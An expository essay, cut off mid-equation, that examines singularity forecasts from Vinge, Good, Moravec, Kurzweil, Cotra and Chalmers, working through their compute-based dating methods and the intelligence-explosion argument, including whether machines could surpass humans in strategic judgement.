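# The singularity as a forecast: when machines might outperform humans, strategic judgement included

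## What a forecast of the singularity claims

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change outpaces people's ability to predict or control it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in the early 1980s. In 1993 he wrote that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, which is still the best-known date for the singularity. The boldest form of the forecast combines Vinge's date with a claim that did not come from him, that machines will surpass humans in every kind of thinking, including the strategic judgement of executives and generals.

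### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He paraphrased the conversation from memory in a single sentence, next to a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day lose interest in science. The sentence gives no date for the singularity and does not mention thinking machines.

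*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1966), begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge and most later writers date the paper to 1965. Good meant a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected it to design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge (1993) later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He claimed less for the computers of his own day, which he considered better than people at routine calculation but worse at imagination.

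Vinge said in a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first venture into print on the subject. In it he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that a novelist who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead would have to put a nuclear war in between. He gave no date for the transition, saying only that it would come "soon".

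In the 2001 interview, Vinge also distinguished his view from von Neumann's. Both men expected the future to become unknowable, but Vinge's reason was that technology "creates something that is smarter than human". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explained that he had two analogies in mind for the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly. The objection that no real quantity can grow forever therefore does not apply to what he meant.

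### The 1993 essay

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
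- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge based the date on hardware. Computing power had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and every route except the biological one depended on it "in large part". In *Technological Singularity*, written for the *Whole Earth Review* later that year, Vinge (1993) dropped "in large part" and wrote that these routes depend on better hardware.

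Vinge based his forecast date on hardware. He argued that it is probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence from a computer until one has the raw power of a human brain. Writing the software would then involve many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well beyond the brain. He expected the step from human equivalence to something greater to be short.

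The forecast also depends on how powerful a brain is. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that means 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, so computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Closing the smaller gap would take about ten doublings of computing power and closing the larger about thirty-three, so two people who agree on the trend can still differ by decades on the date.

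The argument for the window also does not fully support it. If hardware matched the brain only around 2030, and software lagged behind hardware, artificial intelligence would arrive too late. The window holds only if hardware matches the brain earlier or another route leads to superhuman intelligence in time. Vinge thought another route quite possible, and called the amplification of human intellect through networks and interfaces a "much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI.

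He also described how the forecast might fail. If Roger Penrose's and John Searle's well-known arguments against machine minds were right, or if neurons were as powerful as the pessimists feared, he expected the hardware curves to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of each new generation of chips. In notes written ten years later, in 2003, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, thought he had left out the best objection, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into something superhuman. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

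The law is worth working out. Write S for the effectiveness of software and H for that of hardware, so that S = k log H, where k is a constant. Suppose hardware doubles every d years from a starting level H₀. Then H = H₀ · 2^(t/d) after t years, and

S = k log H₀ + (k log 2 / d) · t.

Software effectiveness then grows linearly, by a fixed amount with each doubling of the hardware, so there is no runaway growth. Whether or not the law holds, it exposes a premise of the 1993 essay, that a hardware trend can be used to date the singularity only if computers' abilities keep pace with their speed.

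Vinge reasoned by analogy about what would follow. Natural selection tests a solution by trying it in the world. People can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would have a similar advantage over people, and they could then create more intelligent successors in less time.

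### Three meanings and their evidence

Writers have used "singularity" for several ideas, and they often cite evidence for one as support for another. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong associate them with Ray Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively.

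*Accelerating change* is the thesis that technological progress speeds up further progress, so that each period brings more change than the one before. In a stronger version, change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can extend them into the future. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, extended such curves to predict human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. People can test the thesis with long series of measurements, such as the price of computation or the interval between major inventions. But these trends could continue for a century without any machine outthinking a person. Vinge wrote that without superhuman intellects there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he did not count as a singularity.

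The *event horizon* is a limit to prediction. Once greater intellects than ours drive events, people can no longer foresee or understand them. Relevant evidence would be whether informed observers can still make sense of their world and forecast it with any success. The novelist Bruce Sterling applied roughly that test in a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), observing that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. This was too early to refute Vinge, because his forecast window had not yet opened and his claim concerns the world after superhuman intelligence arrives. But the test is hard to apply at any date, because nobody can confirm in advance that a future is unforeseeable, and bewilderment afterwards might have ordinary causes. Vinge had similar trouble interpreting a possible symptom of the approaching singularity. He had noticed that new ideas, which once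 took decades to reach the wider culture, now took about eighteen months, but he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

An *intelligence explosion* is a runaway rise in machine intelligence that machines cause by designing better machines. The useful evidence about it comes from within AI research, which can show how much AI systems contribute to building their successors and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Chip prices provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion, and the fact that the world was intelligible in 2004 provides none.

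The meanings can also conflict. Anyone who reads dates off smooth curves assumes that the future stays predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. Vinge could use both ideas consistently only because he stopped extending the curve at the event itself. People still confuse the meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about accelerating change, and a graph of an exponential might support it without showing whether machines have passed human intelligence.

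### A forecast in four parts

A forecast is useful only if someone can later judge it right or wrong. It therefore needs a threshold (what exactly must happen), a date, a probability, and a condition under which it applies. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is more specific than most forecasts about the date but vague about the other three.

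Later writers have tried to define the threshold with three terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary enough that a forecast of AGI means little unless it defines the term. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that outperformed every lawyer but cost ten times as much would not qualify. *Superintelligence* is an intellect far better than the best humans in virtually all domains. A forecaster could reasonably expect each of these in a different decade.

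Vinge wrote only of "greater than human intelligence". He distinguished a weak form, a mind like ours running much faster, from a strong form that would differ in kind, and he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking at high speed would add up to any human insight. He did not tie the date to either form. Test scores could not show whether the forecast had come true, since he believed that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defined the event more exactly, as the point at which we "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Because this includes what we might "become", enhanced humans would satisfy Vinge's forecast but not one about machines.

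In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. In the body of the essay, he predicted that it would actually be created in the same thirty years. He then added a window of 2005 to 2030 because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already. Fixed years make the forecast testable, since a prediction of "thirty years from now" can be renewed every year and never expire. As of 2026, the window is still open.

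The forecast's only indication of probability is the word "surprised", and people differ in how unlikely an event must be to surprise them. A one-in-five chance is low enough for one person, while another would be surprised only at one in fifty. Good's "more probable than not" at least means a probability above one half.

Vinge specified the conditions over the following years. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, made the scenario depend on exponential growth in hardware continuing long enough to produce our successors. In his other talk that year, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the likeliest scenario that was not a catastrophe. Vinge (2010) kept both that condition and the original dates. The likeliest non-catastrophic scenario can still have a probability below one half. If, for illustration, the chances were 30 per cent for catastrophe, 40 per cent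 for a singularity and 30 per cent for slower progress, the singularity would be the likeliest non-catastrophic outcome but would still probably not happen.

Vinge did not make his forecast conditional on the absence of laws against the singularity. He argued in 1993 that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

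With the parts in place, his sentence becomes:

Vinge forecast that if computing hardware kept improving at its past pace and no catastrophe intervened, technology would, with high probability, produce an intellect greater than the human one between 2005 and 2030, by at least one of four routes. He gave no figure for the probability.

The forecast is still ambiguous, because Vinge conceded in the same essay that "maybe it won't happen at all". He could mean that the window applies only if a singularity happens some day, in which case reaching 2031 without one would count against its timing but not its possibility. If the window applies without that condition, the forecast would be wrong. The second reading is more useful, because under the first, nobody who expects a singularity eventually would ever have to abandon that expectation.

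### What "even in strategy" adds

Strategic judgement means choosing aims and courses of action under uncertainty, against others who respond, with late and sparse feedback. For example, a company may have to decide whether to spend several billion dollars on a chip factory that will open in four years, without knowing what demand will be. Its rivals can see the factory going up and cut prices or build their own. When the results come in, the managers see one outcome of one decision and cannot observe what the alternative would have brought. Similarly, a commander planning an invasion must choose where to land and decide whether the aim is to take a port, take a capital or divert enemy troops from another front. The defender moves reserves according to scouts' reports and tries to mislead the attacker, and the landing happens only once.

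General brilliance does not guarantee good strategic judgement, and von Neumann, a founder of game theory, may be an example. His friend Ulam recalled that most of his guesses about political events before the Second World War, and military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that he saw history too exclusively in rational terms, possibly because he applied game theory too formally. This is one friend's recollection and proves little, but it illustrates how few large strategic forecasts even a very able person makes that others can score.

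Taken literally, some forecasts already include strategy. HLMI covers every task, and Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses humans in every intellectual activity, so adding "even in strategy" to either is redundant. The words add more to a forecast of AGI, which requires only *most* cognitive work, because a machine could meet that standard and still be a poor strategist. They also make the claim stronger in practice, because people tend to read "superhuman intelligence" loosely, as superhuman performance on whatever researchers happen to measure.

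Including strategy can also make the date later, because machines don't lead in every kind of thinking until they have overtaken people in the last one. That year cannot come before the year for strategy, however early machines win at mathematics or programming. Vinge counted four routes and needed only one to succeed, so his date is the earliest of four possible arrivals. His thirty years therefore can't simply be applied to a claim about machines alone in every domain, including strategy. That claim is at most as likely as his to come true by any given year, and probably much less likely.

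Evidence about strategic judgement is also harder to collect. An examination yields hundreds of scored answers in an afternoon, while a factory or a war yields one result after years, and a faster mind waits just as long for a rival's reply. Vinge's remarks on simulation suggest that a machine that could model its rivals well enough would test its plans internally and need fewer trials in the world. His essay does not address how well anyone can model a rival who is also modelling them.

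Vinge listed automation "replacing higher and higher level jobs" among the symptoms of an approaching singularity. He wrote that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already removed much low-level drudgery, and that truly productive work was becoming the domain of a shrinking elite. A reader who extends that trend may infer that executives and generals would be among the last replaced, but Vinge mentioned neither group and did not discuss strategy anywhere in the essay. The closest he came was to propose partnerships between humans and computers. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of both, and he wanted decision support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

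Vinge's later phrase, "every intellectual and creative dimension", does include strategy, as one dimension among the rest. Yet in the 2010 talk where he repeated it, he also paraphrased the novelist David Brin's picture of a close union between computers and the human brain. The computers would supply the processing power, and the brain would go on supplying "desire, setting goals and aims", which people have always been good at. Strategic judgement starts with choosing aims, so in Brin's picture people would keep that part of it.

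## Dating the singularity from computing power

Vinge dated the singularity from the growth of computer hardware, but his essay contains no calculation. Forecasters who do calculate a date mostly work in the same way. They estimate how much computation a human-level mind needs, chart how much computation a given sum of money has bought each year, and extend that curve until it reaches the estimate. Write C* for the computation required, C₀ for the amount available today and g for the factor by which it grows each year. The wait in years is then

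t = log(C*/C₀) / log g.

If a mind needs a million times more computing power than today's computers supply, and computing power doubles every year, computers will have enough in about twenty years, because twenty doublings is roughly a millionfold increase. People who accept this method can still disagree about how much computing power a mind needs and how fast computing power grows. Critics of the method usually doubt that enough computing power would make a machine able to think.

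### Moravec's estimate of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998) estimated C* from the retina, which neuroscientists understand better than most nerve tissue. Robot vision programs also do a similar job, so the two can be compared. He calculated that a retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

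Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990 that sum bought 1 MIPS, so computing had to become 100 million times cheaper, or halve in price between 26 and 27 times. At one halving every 18 months, that would take 40 years, until 2030. He believed the price had halved every two years after the war but was halving about once a year by the late 1990s, and he expected the hardware to arrive "before 2030".

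Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step, because nobody knows whether the rest of the brain computes as efficiently as the retina. Moravec conceded that his figure was probably too small to simulate individual neurons, and said it applied to very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. He checked it against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips provided the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

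His estimates also changed over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked chips, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | about 1984 |
| late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
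| mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec's forecast date moved back mostly because he stopped assuming a crash programme and assumed instead that machines would have to become cheap first. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the computing power required tenfold and cut the machine's assumed price tenfold, but the date hardly moved because computing costs had started to fall faster.

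Even the last row gives a date only for the hardware. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers gradually flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction among the peaks. In 1998 he expected the peaks to be flooded "within another half century", so machines that match people at everything would arrive about two decades after the hardware. Some readers found even that forecast rash after fifty disappointing years of AI. Moravec replied that for thirty of those years the typical AI program had run on about 1 MIPS, barely the power of an insect.

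In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took the same approach. He compared several estimates of the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec extended a trend in computing power. Kurzweil also offered a theory of why the trend should continue, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In this theory, people use each generation of technology to build the next.

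He set out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

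W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t),

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added the resources that people devote to computation, N = c₃e^(c₄t), which also grow exponentially. With dW/dt = c₂NV, the solution becomes

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil considered the first assumption conservative, because inventions often multiply one another's effects. But if engineers use up the easy ideas, the same computing power yields less new knowledge and the curve flattens.

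Kurzweil's evidence in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He reported that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. He expected the shrinking of transistors, known as Moore's law, to end by 2019. Electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors had already been replaced in turn, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over next. His forecast therefore depends on a new technology arriving each time an old one reaches its limits, as well as on the past trend.

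Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. His forecast is close to Moravec's partly because he assumed that the simple calculations needed for neural networks would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones, which reduces the 200-fold difference in computing power to at most a twofold difference in cost.

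*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...". That leaves about six years after 2023 for software to catch up with hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he set the singularity itself at 2045, when the nonbiological intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. He expected people to merge with this intelligence rather than be left behind by it.

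In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation behind 2045 and found it unclear why the event should require a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Cheap machines that merely equalled all those brains combined would surely disrupt society well before then. Kurzweil's figures also point to about 2049 rather than 2045. He put all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second and resources for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each $1,000 would have to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which his appendix dates to about 2049. Higher spending could close the four-year gap, but the unexplained threshold is a more serious problem because a different threshold would give a different date. According to JD Supra, Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book.

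### Allen and Greaves on software

Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected to get the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this part of the forecast in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' outline, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three possible sources of human-level software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They argued that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, and that a "complexity brake" works against this. In a passage excerpted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the brain's structure becomes harder to understand as researchers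 learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons. If they were right, cheaper chips cannot bring the date forward, because it depends on progress in software, which is slower than progress in hardware.

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. He argued that the brain's design is simpler than its wiring looks, because the genome holds far too little information to specify every connection, so much of the structure must consist of repeated patterns. Moravec had made the same comparison in 1998, between 100 billion neurons and a few billion bits of genome. Kurzweil added that AI researchers needed only to take useful methods from the brain, not reproduce all of it.

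The genome argument limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but it does not show how hard they are to understand. Short instructions can produce very complicated results, and an adult brain also contains decades of experience. Allen and Greaves had the stronger argument on this point, because Kurzweil had curves for the price of computation and the resolution of brain scanners but no comparable curve for understanding what the scanners showed.

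They gave less weight to building from scratch, which is how AI has advanced most since 2011. Engineers now train large neural networks on data, and training produces software that nobody has to write or fully understand. The complexity brake matters much less for this approach. But training takes enormous amounts of computation, so a forecaster has to estimate how much is needed to train a mind as well as to run one.

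### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used computing power to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Cotra was then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains TAI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes the framework as treating "compute" (the computation available for AI) as a key bottleneck. Cotra measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

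She began with the computation that a brain does and estimated how much training a neural network of similar power would need. The amount depends on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, which she called the horizon length. In simplified form,

training compute = compute per second × horizon length in seconds × number of lessons.

A network that learns by guessing the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years for it. Cotra's longest horizon for such feedback ran to years. She also included anchors that required much less or much more computation. The largest was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms. She spread 90 per cent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were too low.

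Cotra then estimated how fast the supply of compute would grow as chips became cheaper, spending rose and better algorithms let companies train equally good models with fewer operations. She calculated a probability of about 46 per cent that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, and gave 2050 as her overall median. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that its date was too late mostly because it underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient a year, but warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main component. Her main source was a study that found the computation image-recognition programs needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months.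 She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a system that did not exist yet.

In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's forecast with data from Epoch. Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions. Computation alone happened to have grown 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency had grown 3.0-fold. Crox put the new rates into a model that Tom Davidson had developed from Cotra's in 2023, and its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

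Alexander treats this as a partial success, since correcting a few growth rates produces a date close to current expectations. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the compute requirement was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander argues that the anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, leaving an average close to a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He admits that this may have been luck. Agreement with current expectations does not confirm the compute requirement either, because those expectations could also be wrong.

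Holden Karnofsky drew a more cautious conclusion on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that within a century people would go from having too little compute to run a brain-sized model to having as much as even quite conservative estimates require. His argument relies on few of Cotra's finer assumptions, but it gives only a century, not a specific year.

### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil had an answer for anyone who thought he had underestimated the brain. In an exchange printed in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would cost nine years, a million seventeen years and a billion twenty-six. The formula in his 2005 appendix bears him out. Its curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year is

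S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The curve reaches his working estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶, at the end of 2022. The same appendix gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation that captures the important details of every neuron and connection, and the curve reaches that figure in 2031.

His reassurance depends on the growth rate. If the requirement is wrong by a factor k, the date moves by log k / log g years. For a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, the delay is:

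| Growth of computing power | Delay |
|---|---|
| doubling every 24 months | 20 years |
| doubling every 18 months | 15 years |
| doubling every 12 months | 10 years |
| 3.6-fold a year | 5.4 years |
| fivefold a year | 4.3 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 2.9 years |

The slower rates are for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, while the faster ones are for the training of the largest AI models, on which companies also spend more each year. The last rate also includes improvements in algorithms.

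Kurzweil has more recently described slower growth. In an interview about his 2024 book, he told Science Friday that computing power per dollar forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means that its doubling time is constant and the growth is not double exponential. He said a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest count. That is 54 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 19 months. At this pace, an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the forecast by nearly sixteen years instead of nine.

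An error in the growth rate can shift the forecast more than an error in the compute requirement, because it affects every year of the wait. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, and Alexander describes the remaining gap as twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in nearly 22 years, around 2042; if it grows 10.7-fold, the gap closes in under 12 years, around 2032. That ten-year difference is nearly twice the time Cotra would have saved at the slower rate by making the requirement 1,000 times smaller. Her own median was later than 2042 because she used a wide range of requirements and expected growth to slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for the most important growth rates. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent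 chance to dates as early as today's median.

The horizon length matters most for strategy. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so a skill with feedback after a year could need 30 million times the training compute of one with feedback after a second. That adds more than thirteen years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold. Alexander doubts that AGI needs such long horizons, because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year. This argument is good for most office work but less convincing for a decision such as whether to build a chip factory, which can turn out to be a mistake even if every part goes well.

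### Limits to growth

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law continues indefinitely. If it does, people will eventually have enough compute for almost any method, however inefficient. Alexander replied that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption mattered little. But his reply relies on recent growth, most of which did not come from Moore's law.

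Training compute grows when companies spend more, when computation gets cheaper and when training runs last longer. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years, so that a fixed budget buys 1.4 times as much each year. For training compute to keep growing 3.6-fold a year, higher spending and longer runs must then supply the remaining factor of about 2.5 a year. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a company that trained one model for five years would finish with an outdated product. If the remaining growth has to come from spending alone, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $107 billion in five years and $11 trillion in ten, more than a third of the annual output of the United States.

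Electricity sets a similar limit. If chips also become 1.4 times more energy-efficient each year, a run that draws 100 megawatts today would draw nearly 11 gigawatts in five years, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Chip supply can fall behind sooner, since a new factory takes years to build. The philosopher Toby Ord and others expect the growth of compute to slow. Fast growth cannot last for decades, but these figures don't establish the year it will slow.

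The usual answer is that better algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute. If AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than is available now, getting there would take about three years at the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year. If spending stops rising and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, while algorithms still improve threefold, it would take just under five years. If algorithmic progress also slows, to the 30 per cent a year that Cotra assumed, it would take more than eleven.

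Growth in computing power and progress in algorithms might well slow together, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on the same scarce chips. The factor of three is also hard to measure. Alexander notes that apparent progress differs by a factor of about ten between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. When the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, it is hard to tell how much of a model's improvement came from each.

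## The argument from machines that improve machines

Forecasts based on computing power assume that people make all the improvements until a human-level machine arrives. Good's argument concerns what happens once machines can do that work. If he was right, superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, so a predicted date for one would be nearly right for the other. Otherwise, machines could match people in one decade and be only slightly better several decades later.

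### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would surpass people at that too. If people built it, it can design something better than anything people can build, and so better than itself. Its successor may improve on it in turn. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but this does not follow. An endless series of improvements can add up to very little if each is smaller than the last, and in this passage Good gave no reason to expect that they would stay large. He also did not estimate how long each one would take.

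### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects it has to say where it fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His conclusion that there will be AI++ has three premises:

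- *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
- *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three of Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. His time frames are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades. He took the explosion seriously, but wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him. He thought it more likely than not before 2100.

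Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. First, the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would be AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He replied to Penrose that if the brain relies on exotic physical processes, engineers could build devices that use the same processes. He answered Searle by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine that understood nothing would still count as intelligent if its outputs were good enough. These arguments make human-level AI look possible, but they give little evidence of when it will come, and Chalmers conceded that every approach had proved surprisingly difficult.

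The extension premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone who denies the extension premise has to believe that human intelligence is at or near a limit, which would be an odd coincidence.

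The argument depends most on the amplification premise, which requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and gave an example of how it might fail. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent, even after infinitely many generations.

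Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can have large effects on design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison shows that ability matters a great deal within the human range, but not that the pattern continues far above it. His better reply was that even if intelligence stopped rising after a few generations, machines that thought a thousand times faster than people would have much of the same effect.

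Whether the gains look proportionate also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers noted that if the argument works on one measure, it will fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence, so economists who study the question usually start with something they can measure.

### A growth model

One such quantity is software efficiency, A, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The economist Charles Jones published a suitable equation in 1995, originally for the productivity of a whole economy:

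dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β).

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software's efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

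Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, R is proportional to A. The growth rate g, which is dA/dt divided by A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and so

dg/dt = (λ − β)g².

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. If they are equal, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. Starting from a growth rate g₀, the solution is

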